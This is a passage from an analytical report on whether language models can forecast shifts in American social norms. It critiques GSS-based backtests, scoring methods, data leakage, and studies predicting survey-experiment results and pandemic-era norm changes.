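The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. It is (2 + 1 + 5 + 4)/4, or 3 points, for the forecaster and 3.5 points for the naive baseline, which repeats the last survey. The forecaster therefore improves on the baseline by half a point, or about 14%. This comparison matters more than the error itself, because an error of 3 points would be poor on questions where opinion barely moves and excellent where it moves by 20 points.

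Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside the stated ranges. Here it is two out of four, or 50%, when it should be about 90%. With only four questions this could be bad luck, but the same coverage over 40 questions would show that the forecaster was much too confident.

High coverage alone doesn't prove skill, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the result. Nor does good calibration alone, meaning a close match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals electing a pope from among themselves. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information about who will win.

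The continuous ranked probability score rewards a forecaster for being both close and suitably confident. The forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible results. If *X* and *X′* are two independent random draws from those probabilities, and *y* is the actual result, the score is

average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X′*|.

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the result. The second lowers the score for forecasts that express more uncertainty. Lower scores are better. On marijuana, where the result was 68%, three forecasts centred on 66% would score as follows.

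| Forecast | Average distance from result | Half the average gap between draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% for certain | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 62%, 66% or 70%, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 46%, 66% or 86%, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ | 11 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The moderately uncertain forecast does best and the very vague one does worst. If the result had been exactly 66%, the certain forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the moderate one 0.5. For a forecast of a single number, the score is the absolute error, so a researcher can compare it directly with the naive baseline's error of 8.

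### Ten questions that count as one

All these scores are averages, and an average over many questions is less reliable than it looks if opinion on those questions moves together. Suppose a forecaster with no skill guesses that opinion will become more liberal on ten questions. If each question is an independent coin toss, the chance of being right on all ten is about one in a thousand. If all ten are about abortion and opinion on them always moves together, the chance is one in two.

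Most cases lie in between. If the errors on *n* questions all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the average is only as reliable as an average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. Ten abortion questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Fifty such questions would still be worth only about 1.2, so adding more of them hardly helps.

Questions on different subjects can also depend on one shared cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. A forecaster who treated one result as certain had a good chance of beating a more honest rival who allowed for both. If researchers test many models, the best score may just reflect a lucky guess. Similarly, a model that predicts that every liberal trend will continue could score well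 on norms because the test covers a liberal decade. Researchers can address this by repeating the test from several starting dates, including some before periods when opinion moved the other way, and by counting related questions as a group.

### Choosing questions after seeing the answers

Researchers want to test forecasts on interesting questions, which are usually the ones where opinion changed a lot. Choosing those questions favors any forecaster that predicts change. In the four-question example, the forecaster beats the naive baseline only because of the marijuana question. On the other three, the forecaster misses by 3.3 points on average and the baseline by 2. If a researcher tested only the marijuana question, the forecaster would look excellent, with a miss of 2 points against the baseline's 8.

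Marijuana and same-sex relations are famous examples because opinion on them moved so far in one direction for so long. A fair test would use every question that the GSS repeated over the chosen period, or a random sample of them, and fix the list before anyone looked at the results. Hout's analysis of 283 GSS variables shows that there are plenty of questions, including many without a clear trend within generations.

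Automatically generated questions can have the same fault. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions written from news reports are biased towards events that happened, because newspapers rarely report that nothing changed. Norm questions drawn from articles about "shifting attitudes" would leave out most of the attitudes that did not change.

### When the interview changes

A survey result can also change because the survey itself has changed. The GSS relied mainly on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic, and has since moved largely to the web. People may admit to unpopular views more readily online than to an interviewer in person.

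Suppose that 30% of Americans think same-sex relations are always wrong, and that a sixth of them hide this from an interviewer. A survey done face to face would measure 25%. If the survey moved online two years later and everyone answered honestly, it would measure 30%, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted no change in opinion would appear to be off by 5 points.

A similar effect could explain part of the slight rise in opposition to same-sex relations that Downey found after 2020. NORC's 2022 experiment, which varied the order of web and face-to-face interviews, is evidence against a large effect. But if each order produced a mixture of web and face-to-face answers, the experiment would have understated any difference between the two. The effect could also be large on a few sensitive questions and absent from most others.

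Scoring only forecasts from one face-to-face round to another, such as from 2010 to 2018, would avoid the problem, but the training data of today's commercial models includes text about all of those results. To avoid leakage, researchers have to test a model with a cutoff in late 2023 on the 2024 round or a later one, after the change to the web. The naive baseline then has an advantage because it repeats the 2022 figure, which already includes any effect of answering online. A model that extends a trend from decades of face-to-face interviews could score worse than the baseline even if it predicted the change in opinion correctly.

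## How accurately have language models forecast later survey answers?

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, asked OpenAI models to forecast GSS results, including some from the 2024 round, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. The paper is a single-author preprint from PolicyEngine, which makes software for estimating how policies affect households. Ghenis calls the study exploratory because it had no preregistered plan and the explanation for its most striking result was developed afterwards. The models did moderately well in a test over 14 years, though part of the answer may have been in one model's training data. The three-year forecast for the best-known question was badly wrong.

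### Forecasting 2024 from 2010

For the longer test, Ghenis gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the results up to 2010 for 16 GSS questions and asked it to predict the 2024 figures. The table shows the percentage of people giving each answer, with the largest increases first. Misses, including the naive baseline's, are in percentage points.

| Answer | 2010 | Forecast | 2024 | Model's miss | Baseline's miss |
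|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalise marijuana | 48 | 60 | 68 | 8 | 20 |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 34 | 37 | 51 | 14 | 17 |
| Allow abortion for any reason | 44 | 46 | 60 | 14 | 16 |
| Too little spending on health | 60 | 80 | 74 | 6 | 14 |
| Premarital sex not wrong | 53 | 56 | 65 | 9 | 12 |
| Government should reduce inequality | 42 | 45 | 54 | 9 | 12 |
| Government should help the poor | 28 | 30 | 39 | 9 | 11 |
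| Too little spending on the environment | 57 | 60 | 66 | 6 | 9 |
| Most people try to be fair | 38 | 40 | 46 | 6 | 8 |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Too little spending on education | 72 | 75 | 76 | 1 | 4 |
| Women are suited to politics | 79 | 81 | 82 | 1 | 3 |
| Approve of the ban on school prayer | 44 | 46 | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Call themselves liberal | 29 | 31 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
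| Require gun permits | 74 | 72 | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| Most people can be trusted | 33 | 31 | 25 | 6 | 8 |

The model's forecasts were off by 6.4 points on average, and the baseline's by 9.2. Nearly half of the model's advantage came from the questions about marijuana and about health spending. On 12 of the other 14 questions, the model was two or three points closer than the baseline, and on the remaining two it was two points further off. The model mostly predicted too little change.

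A forecaster could have matched the model's average miss of 6.4 points without reading the questions, by adding seven points to every 2010 figure. Nobody in 2010 could have known to choose seven, but any whole number from five to ten would have given an average miss between 6.1 and 6.9. The model's score is therefore weak evidence that it could predict which opinions would change.

The model also predicted the direction of change only slightly better than a rule of always guessing that the liberal or more trusting answer would become more common. Ghenis reports that the model was right on 15 of the 16 questions, but the results table marks only 14 as correct. The rule would have been right on 13. The model did better than the rule on gun permits and social trust, where it correctly predicted declines, and worse on the death penalty. Ghenis acknowledges that choosing only questions with some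 historical change may have made the model look more accurate. The preprint's list of questions also includes same-sex relations, but the results table for this test omits it.

The largest doubt is about leakage, because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and so covered more than 11 of the 14 years, including the GSS rounds from 2012 to 2018. The 60% forecast for marijuana almost exactly matches the GSS result from 2018.

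However, the model didn't just repeat the latest figures it might have seen. The preprint gives 2018 results for five of the 16 questions: abortion, premarital sex, gun permits, the death penalty and spending on racial issues. Those results differed from the 2024 figures by 4.6 points on average, while the model's forecasts were off by 9.8. On racial spending, it forecast 37%, although the GSS had found 56% in 2018. Leakage may still have helped with some questions, but the test can't show which.

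### A forecast that the model could not look up

The second test avoids this problem because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and NORC conducted the 2024 interviews between April and December. Ghenis dates the release of the results to late 2024, while NORC announced it in June 2025. Both dates are well after the cutoff.

GPT-4o was told that it was a social scientist in 2021 and asked what percentage of Americans would say in 2024 that same-sex relations were "not wrong". The prompt included six past results: 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69%, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%. In the 2024 survey, 54.7% gave that answer.

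GPT-4o's forecast missed by 14.3 points, about twice the naive baseline's error. Extending a straight line through the 2010 and 2021 figures gives between 67% and 68%, so the forecast implied slightly faster growth in acceptance than before. GPT-4o also forecast 73% support for legalising marijuana, with a range of 70% to 76%, but the result was 68.5%. Both results were below the forecast ranges.

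The instruction to imagine 2021 probably made the task harder than necessary. GPT-4o's training period extended past the release of the 2022 GSS, in which acceptance was 61%, and past a seven-point fall in Gallup's figure in May 2023. A forecaster working in October 2023 would have had both warnings. The test shows how GPT-4o continued a series that stopped in 2021, which may not be the best forecast it could have made.

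The preprint's introduction nevertheless claims that language models beat time-series methods, including linear extrapolation, by a factor of 2.2, not the 1.44 in the results. The likely source is *Simulating Values*, a book chapter in which Ghenis describes GPT-4o's forecasts for 2024 on 17 questions. GPT-4o's average error was 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for linear extrapolation and 10.6 for the historical mean. The factor of 2.2 therefore compares GPT-4o with the historical mean. Against linear extrapolation, the factor is 1.5.

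The historical mean is a very weak baseline when opinion has moved one way for decades. The six past results for same-sex relations average 36%, so this method would have forecast a sharp fall from 62%. The chapter doesn't compare GPT-4o with the naive baseline of repeating the latest figures, which is much harder to beat over three years. The preprint gives 2021 and 2024 figures for six questions, and repeating the 2021 figures would have missed by only 3.3 points on average. Answers to the other 11 questions may have changed more, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o was less accurate than the naive baseline, but there is no good evidence that it was more accurate.

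### Was the fall in acceptance real?

Ghenis suggests that the fall in 2024 may be short-term noise, caused partly by a polarised election year and the survey's move online, but accepts that nobody yet knows whether it will last. If it is noise, GPT-4o's forecast may have been more accurate than it looks.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall in acceptance, which was about seven points from 2021 and six from 2022. Each GSS round has a sampling error of two to three points, so the difference between two rounds is uncertain by roughly three to four points.

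The timing of the fall in acceptance doesn't match the survey's move online. Acceptance rose between the face-to-face round of 2018 and the mixed round of 2021. It then fell between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, both of which Ghenis describes as mainly web-based. A change in the mix of web and face-to-face interviews could still have contributed, but a separate survey conducted only by telephone found a similar fall. The table compares the GSS with Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), with all figures in percent.

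| | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS: same-sex relations not wrong at all | 57 | 62 | 61 | – | 55 | – | – |
| Gallup: gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable | 67 | 69 | 71 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| Gallup: same-sex marriage should be valid | 67 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 65 |

Gallup's question is easier to agree with, which probably explains its higher figures, but the changes are similar. Between 2022 and 2024, the GSS figure fell by six points and Gallup's by seven. Gallup's fall also came before the election year and has lasted through two polls since. Support for same-sex marriage fell later and more gradually.

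The fall therefore looks real, but it has reversed only the increase between about 2019 and 2022, and most of the much larger increase since 2001 remains. Gallup had also found 63% acceptance in 2017 and 2019, so its latest figure, like the GSS figure, is close to its level before the pandemic.

The surveys agree less about whose views changed. In the GSS, acceptance fell between 2021 and 2024 by seven points among Republicans, five among Democrats and two among independents. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that acceptance has fallen 21 points among Republicans since 2022 and has not changed meaningfully among Democrats. Most of the Republican fall had happened by 2024, when acceptance among Republicans was 40% (Gallup, 2024).

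The GSS party figures also can't fully explain the seven-point fall for the whole country. The three changes average less than five points, which implies that the mix of respondents changed too. The 2021 round had an unusually low response rate and may have included too many accepting people. If so, the 62% that GPT-4o started from was already somewhat high.

The GSS shows falls of ten points among people aged 18 to 29 and 45 to 64, and of seven or eight points in the other age groups. Ghenis takes this as evidence against a simple account based on generational replacement. Gallup, by contrast, found that acceptance rose from 72% in 2024 to 81% in 2026 among 18-to-34-year-olds and fell from 57% to 48% among people aged 55 and over. These groups contain only a few hundred respondents each, so swings of this size could be largely chance, and the evidence that the young led the fall is weak.

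Other opinions didn't all move in the same direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the GSS found less support for spending on racial issues and less acceptance of premarital sex, while support for abortion rights rose by one percentage point and opinion on the death penalty did not change. In 2026, Gallup found record lows in the moral acceptance of birth control and gambling. A forecaster who assumed that everything would become more liberal, or who expected a general conservative turn, would have been wrong about several questions.

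### Confidence ranges and forecasts for 2030

GPT-4o's narrow range for same-sex relations was typical. Across the study, the 90% ranges contained the result only about 40% to 50% of the time, and the ranges from statistical methods were no better.

Ghenis also asked GPT-4o for several points on a probability distribution, such as the value that the result had a 10% chance of falling below. On 17 questions for 2024, the ranges meant to contain half the results contained 47%, which is about right, but the ranges meant to contain 80% contained only 59% (ten of the 17). GPT-4o's forecasts apparently reflected ordinary variation fairly well but underestimated the chance of a large surprise.

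Widening every range by 21% gave the best continuous ranked probability score. But Ghenis chose that percentage using the same 2024 results, so only a later survey can show whether the correction works. Ghenis also applied the correction to long-term forecasts, including these for 2030. All figures are percentages of respondents.

| Answer | 2024 result | Forecast for 2030 | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
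| Same-sex relations not wrong | 55 | 66 | 57–75 |
| Legalise marijuana | 68 | 72 | 57–87 |
| Premarital sex not wrong | 65 | 70 | 59–81 |
| Allow abortion for any reason | 60 | 60 | 51–69 |
| Oppose the death penalty | 40 | 42 | 33–51 |
| Most people can be trusted | 25 | 28 | 21–35 |
| Call themselves liberal | 29 | 30 | 25–35 |

Acceptance of same-sex relations would have to rise by 11 points in six years, or about 1.8 points a year, for the first forecast to come true. That was the average rate from 2010 to 2021, so the old trend would have to resume immediately at its full rate. The 2024 result is already below the bottom of the range, and Gallup's 2025 and 2026 polls show no sign of a recovery yet.

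Ghenis presents these as registered predictions for later surveys to check, which is a strength of the study. But *Simulating Values* gives a different 2030 forecast for same-sex relations, 62% with a range of 49% to 75%. It also puts acceptance in 2022 at 72%, where the preprint has 61%, and so describes a fall of 17 points. Anyone who scores the predictions in 2030 will need to decide beforehand which version to use. The ranges also need to be capped at 100%, since the one for marijuana in 2100 runs from 57% to 103%.

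### Filling gaps in the survey record

Kim and Lee (2023) got much better results on a related task in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, using a language model to estimate GSS answers for years in which NORC had not asked a question. For example, the GSS has asked about same-sex marriage regularly only since the 2000s, but a historian might want to know how people would have answered in 1985.

Their system represents each question, respondent and survey year as an embedding of 50 numbers. The question embeddings come from Alpaca-7B, a fairly small language model. The system learns the respondent and year embeddings from 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. It then combines the three embeddings to estimate the probability that a person would agree with a statement in a given year. Averaging these probabilities across people, with survey weights, gives an estimate for the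 country.

Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding about a tenth of the question-year pairs and, in a separate test, a tenth of the questions altogether. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen person who agreed above one who disagreed, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1. It scored 0.862 when it had seen the question in other years, but only 0.701 when it had never seen the question. The difference was larger for estimates of national percentages, which came within five percentage points of the survey result for 73.6% of the hidden question-year pairs but only 17.5% of the results on hidden questions.

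Kim and Lee call it forecasting when the hidden year came after every year for which the system had answers to the question. The average miss was 4.9 points in these cases, compared with 3.4 when the hidden year fell between known ones. A miss of 4.9 points would be respectable for a forecast several years ahead, but the system had data that no forecaster has. For example, when it estimated support for marijuana in 2018, it had already been trained on the same 2018 respondents' answers about abortion, religion and many other subjects.

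When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers representing respondents, the score fell from 0.857 to 0.720, but shuffling the numbers for survey years lowered it only to 0.849. The system seems to work mainly by inferring what sort of person is answering and how such people respond to similar questions. It wasn't just copying a near-identical answer, because it stayed fairly accurate when the researchers hid whole groups of related questions, with an average error of 5.3 points. However, a forecaster in 2010 would have no 2018 respondents to make these inferences about.

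The system's average error over all the hidden years was 3.8 points, compared with 3.0 for the best of four simple curves fitted to each question's past results. But the curves need at least two earlier results, and the GSS has asked 60% of its questions only once. With one earlier result, the system's average error was 5.1 points. The system did better than the curves when the nearest known result was at least three years away (4.7 points against 5.4). Language models may therefore be most useful where there are too few earlier results to fit a trend, because they can use information from similar questions.

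### Tests on other surveys

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, used the World Values Survey to predict changes in China and the United States. They grouped respondents by sex, age, education and income, so that one group might be middle-aged women with a degree and a medium income. They then fine-tuned models from five families to predict a group's answer in one wave from its answer in the previous wave. A second version also received news events from the years between the waves. The final predictions were for 2017 in the United States and 2018 in China.

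The best results were 31% better than the researchers' "Vanilla" baseline on questions included in training and 34% better on new ones. The tests are less demanding than they sound, for three reasons. The target answers were years old by the time of the study, so they may have been in the models' training data. The version that used events was given news through the year before the survey, which someone forecasting from the previous wave would not have had. Each group's answer was the one most of its members chose, so a rise in support for a policy from 51% to 90% would count as no change, while a rise from 49% to 51% would count as a reversal.

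An older approach used news to predict opinion over much shorter periods. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of the language model BERT on one week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. They then had each copy fill in the missing word in a statement, such as "necessary" or "unnecessary" in a statement about closing businesses, and compared the probabilities it gave those words with the answers of people who got most of their news from that outlet.

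The correlation was .458, compared with .274 for BERT without the extra news, which suggests that coverage contains some information about its audience's opinions. But a correlation across outlets and questions can be high even if a model never detects a change over time. Chu and colleagues came closer to forecasting when they used one month's news to predict the next month's answers to surveys on consumer confidence. Confidence in the economy moves much faster than most norms, so success there would be weak evidence that a model could predict changes over a decade.

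Commercial models did poorly during the 2024 American presidential campaign. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined almost daily predictions of how voters would rate the candidates in exit polls, and compared nine model versions with five polls from July to October. All nine overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was well over 80%. Predictions for Donald Trump were closer, and were too high or too low depending on the poll.

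Internet access didn't reliably help. Models with a search tool changed their predictions more often but kept the same bias, while GPT-4o without one gave the same figure for Trump throughout. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had much less text about Harris as a candidate because she had only recently entered the race. Part of the error may also arise because some of the polls covered all adults while the prompt asked about voters, but that difference can hardly account for an error of more than 20 points.

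Language models do not seem to consistently overestimate how liberal the public is. GPT-4o overestimated both Harris's popularity and the acceptance of same-sex relations, but in the 14-year test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct mostly underestimated how many people would give the liberal answer. Both models may simply have been wrong about how quickly opinion was changing.

All these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of norm forecasts with the leading models of 2026. Some newer work uses surveys conducted after a model's cutoff. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has a cutoff of June 2024, and a German election survey from early 2025. But the model fills in answers that some respondents left out, so it again has other information from the same survey. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating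 LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with yearly surveys from before and after their cutoffs, but the respondents are computer security staff and the questions are about their tools and staffing.

A better test would be easy to set up. Researchers could register current models' forecasts before NORC releases its next results. They could tell the models the true date and let them use all the information they have, including the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations, rather than asking them to imagine an earlier year.

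## Can models predict how norms respond to new conditions?

Extending a trend works only while its causes persist. Suppose factories could grow chicken meat from cells at half the price of a farmed bird. People who accept slaughter because they see no affordable alternative might begin to condemn it, while people who think chickens don't matter would have no new reason to object. A forecaster would need to know how many people belong to each group, which a trend line through past polls on eating meat doesn't show.

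A language model may have an advantage in predicting how norms respond to new conditions, because its training text includes people's reasons as well as their opinions. But it has to infer how people will react to a new change from how they reacted to other changes, and the reasons people write down may not be the ones that motivate them.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments offer a partial test because they measure what causes people's answers to change. Researchers randomly choose who reads a message, then ask everyone the same question. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

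The strongest evidence that models can predict such effects comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), a *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers gave GPT-4 the message, the survey question and a profile of an imaginary participant. The profiles specified age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. GPT-4 estimated how each of these people would answer, and the predicted effect was the difference between its estimates with and without the message.

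The predicted and actual effects were strongly correlated, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

Some of the experiments were public before GPT-4's training data ended, so it could have recalled their results. The researchers therefore looked separately at experiments that nobody had published or posted by then. The correlation remained high (0.90 in the earlier version), which is good evidence against simple recall. GPT-4 had presumably read about many similar experiments, but human experts rely on those too.

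A separate study co-written by Jan K. Woike tested forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. Training on past experiments can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies outside its training data were 36% more closely aligned with the real distributions of answers.

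GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large an effect would be. Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* study, notes that its predicted effects were around twice the real ones. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect, but the model overstates the strongest effect by four points.

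Human forecasters also overestimate effects, as taz reports, and halving every prediction would remove most of the error. But researchers know to halve the predictions only because they can compare them with hundreds of real results. They have no similar set of results for inventions that changed how people see an entire practice.

The predictions were also less accurate for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that each compare many interventions. According to taz, the megastudies included field experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled experts, so these effects may be harder for anyone to predict. Even so, field experiments are closer to everyday life than surveys are, so a drop in accuracy there is discouraging for anyone hoping to forecast changes across a whole society.

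### How a survey message differs from a lasting change

A typical survey experiment measures the first few minutes of a change in opinion. Participants read a message that someone else chose and usually answer straight away. They don't hear the other side's reply, discuss the message with their families, or lose friends for agreeing with it. Jansson and Strimling's experiment on moral arguments had the same limits.

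What happens after a message first persuades people can matter more than how many it persuades at first. Suppose a message persuades 4% of a town. Each week, half of the converts return to their old opinion, but each convert also persuades 0.4 other people on average. The number of converts is then multiplied by 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9, every week, and after ten weeks only 1.4% of the town holds the new opinion. If each convert persuades 0.6 others instead, the weekly multiplier is 1.1 and the share grows to 10.4%. A survey experiment would measure the same initial four-point effect in both cases. To forecast the outcome, a model would also need to know how long people stay persuaded and how often they persuade others.

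GPT-4 also received the exact wording of each message, whereas someone forecasting the effects of cheap cultured meat would first have to guess what people will see and hear about it. An early food-poisoning scandal, for example, could matter more than any argument about animals.

### What if everyone were as well off as the richest quarter?

In the absence of experiments, it is tempting to forecast the effect of a new condition by finding people who already live under something like it. In the 2024 GSS, acceptance of same-sex relations rose steadily with income:

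| | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say same-sex relations are not wrong (%) | 43 | 54 | 61 | 67 |

The average of the four figures is about 56%. If new technology made everyone as well off as the richest quarter, and everyone then came to share that quarter's view, acceptance would rise by 11 points to 67%. This forecast depends on several assumptions about causes.

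Using the GSS differences between income groups to predict the effect of higher incomes assumes, first, that income itself causes those differences. In a hypothetical country, only education affects this opinion, so that 70% of graduates accept same-sex relations and 40% of everyone else does, whatever they earn. If graduates made up 10%, 47%, 70% and 90% of the four income quarters, acceptance would be 43%, 54%, 61% and 67%, as in the GSS. Yet doubling or tripling everyone's income would leave the average at 56%, because it would create no new graduates. Age, religion and city life could distort the comparison in the same way. Opinions could also affect income, if people with liberal views are more willing to move to cities where wages are higher.

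The forecast also assumes that absolute income matters, rather than income relative to other people's. Someone may feel secure and generous because they earn more than most of their neighbours. If everyone's income rose together, the lowest-earning quarter would still earn less than everyone else, and might feel no more secure than before.

Finally, the prediction would hold only if whatever made people rich did not also change their opinions in other ways. A technology that tripled incomes by replacing most workers might also make people angry, idle or suspicious of the companies that own it. Today's high earners mostly have jobs, so their answers are a poor guide to how people would think if they had high incomes without working.

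Past changes suggest that income can't be the main cause of this trend. Acceptance rose 20 points between 2010 and 2021, nearly twice the calculated effect of moving everyone into the top quarter. It then fell about seven points by 2024, although Americans had not become drastically poorer. Income may still have some effect, and if half of each gap in the table were due to income, the average would rise to about 62%. A better estimate would come from following people who became richer for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as lottery winners.

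A language model could easily make the same mistake as the simple calculation, because training on text teaches it which opinions and circumstances occur together. The text also contains economists' and sociologists' arguments about what causes what, which a model can use if asked. But a model's plausible causal explanation may just repeat a popular theory, and popular theories have failed in real cases.

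### Inglehart's theory and its critics

The most influential theory linking prosperity with values comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* (Pasin, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in Inglehart's theory, people who feel their survival is insecure hold tightly to their own group, its traditions and strong leaders. People who feel secure become more tolerant of outsiders, more open to new ideas and more supportive of equality. Rising prosperity should therefore gradually make values more liberal.

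Inglehart's theory gives some support to the forecast based on income, but it predicts a much slower change. Inglehart held that people form their basic values before adulthood and later change them relatively little, so their values depend mostly on how secure they felt as children. An adult who becomes rich at 45 would mostly keep the values of a poorer childhood. Suppose only new adults adopt the richest quarter's view, and they replace 2% of the adult population each year. After ten years, they would raise average acceptance by only about two points (20% of 11). Even this estimate is probably too high, because most of these new adults would have spent part of their childhood under the old conditions.

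Some values change faster than this. Pasin and colleagues point out that support for same-sex marriage grew rapidly after decades of stability. Strimling and his co-authors criticised the theory for not predicting which opinions will change fastest. That is also a serious weakness in a forecasting tool, since prosperity rose for supporters of gay rights and opponents of euthanasia alike.

The theory is also hard to refute if nobody measures security in advance. A supporter could attribute the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations to the pandemic or to inflation, both of which made many people feel less secure. But a supporter could nearly always find some threat to explain a conservative shift, or some improvement to explain a liberal one. A fair test needs a large, sudden change in security, with surveys from before and after it.

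### Norms in 43 countries before and during the pandemic

COVID-19 provided such a test by accident. Researchers had surveyed people in 43 countries about norms and values between April and December 2019, and they repeated the survey between March and July 2020. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 30,431 people.

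Researchers use the term cultural tightness for how strict a society's norms are and how readily it punishes people who break them. Countries with a history of disease, war and natural disasters tend to be tighter. One theory is that threats make people rely more on shared rules, even rules that have nothing to do with the threat. Before looking at the new data, Andrighetto and colleagues registered the prediction that the pandemic would make cultures tighter and that people would punish norm-breakers more.

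Norms instead loosened slightly. Average tightness fell from 1.90 to 1.81, and people reported confronting norm-breakers and gossiping about them a little less. Disapproval of other bad behaviour, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral, did not change consistently.

Norms about washing hands were the exception. The survey listed six situations, such as coming home or shaking someone's hand, and asked in which people should wash their hands. The average number of situations chosen rose from 4.07 to 4.50, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries that had usable answers. It tended to rise more in countries where people were more afraid of the disease, but the rise was not clearly linked to how strict the government's restrictions were.

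Pasin and colleagues used the same surveys to examine broader values, so their results are not fully independent. They expected people to become more traditional, more dutiful and more focused on their own group, as Inglehart's theory and several others suggested, but none of these values changed measurably. The share of people who named disease as a threat to society rose from 54% to 70%, and people became stricter about where it is acceptable to spit. Fear of disease did not lead to a general dislike of outsiders, and the share naming immigration as a threat stayed at about 28%.

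These studies cover only the first months of the pandemic and mostly surveyed students in cities, so they can't rule out the kind of slower change Inglehart had in mind. Anyone who expected a quick, general tightening of norms would still have been wrong, and many people did expect it. Pasin and colleagues mention surveys in which behavioural scientists and ordinary Americans predicted that the pandemic would increase prejudice and traditionalism.

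A language model trained on everything written by 2019 would have been trained on the research linking disease with strict norms, and might well have made the same wrong forecast as the experts. A simpler rule, that people change only the norms that help with their immediate problem, would have worked better, but it is easier to choose that rule now than it was in early 2020.

New norms can also reinforce themselves. *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed Americans through the pandemic, asking how often they wore masks, how common they thought mask wearing was, and how much they thought others approved of it. Seeing other people wear masks led them to wear masks more often. A forecast based only on how dangerous the disease was would have missed this feedback.

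### Forecasting the pandemic's politics from 2019

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used a version of GPT-3 whose training text ended in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 became widely known. The researchers had it answer questions about vaccines, masks and lockdowns, first as a liberal Democrat and then as a conservative Republican, and compared the answers with surveys from the following years.

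GPT-3 reproduced the real difference between the parties in 84% of cases. Its simulated liberals were more willing to wear masks and get vaccinated and more supportive of lockdowns, while its simulated conservatives were more likely to call masks and vaccines a personal decision. Kozlowski and colleagues also asked for reasons and sorted more than 4,500 of them by theme. Much of the gap reflected differences over freedom, safety, and trust in government and scientists, all of which divided the parties long before 2020. They conclude that views on the pandemic mostly followed existing political divisions.

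GPT-3 succeeded under a new condition, and the kind of leakage that affects most backtests can't explain the result. But the task was easier than forecasting a norm, because GPT-3 had to predict which party would be more cautious, not how many Americans would wear masks. A forecaster who simply assumed that liberals would favour more government action on public health would probably have scored well too. The study compared GPT-3 with chance, which is a lower standard than that assumption. The questions may also have given away part of the answer, because asking whether the government should end a mask mandate reveals that such mandates exist.

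Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that wrong predictions could also be useful, by showing where a movement or a leader had changed the course of debate. But a wrong prediction might equally mean that the model had misunderstood conservatives. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to check whether the model correctly described the same groups' opinions on older issues.

### The contraceptive pill and sexual norms

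Technology can change a norm by removing the harm that people gave as a reason for it. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Until then, one of the main practical arguments against sex before marriage was that a woman could become pregnant without a husband. The pill made that much less likely and gave women control over contraception, which had often depended on men.

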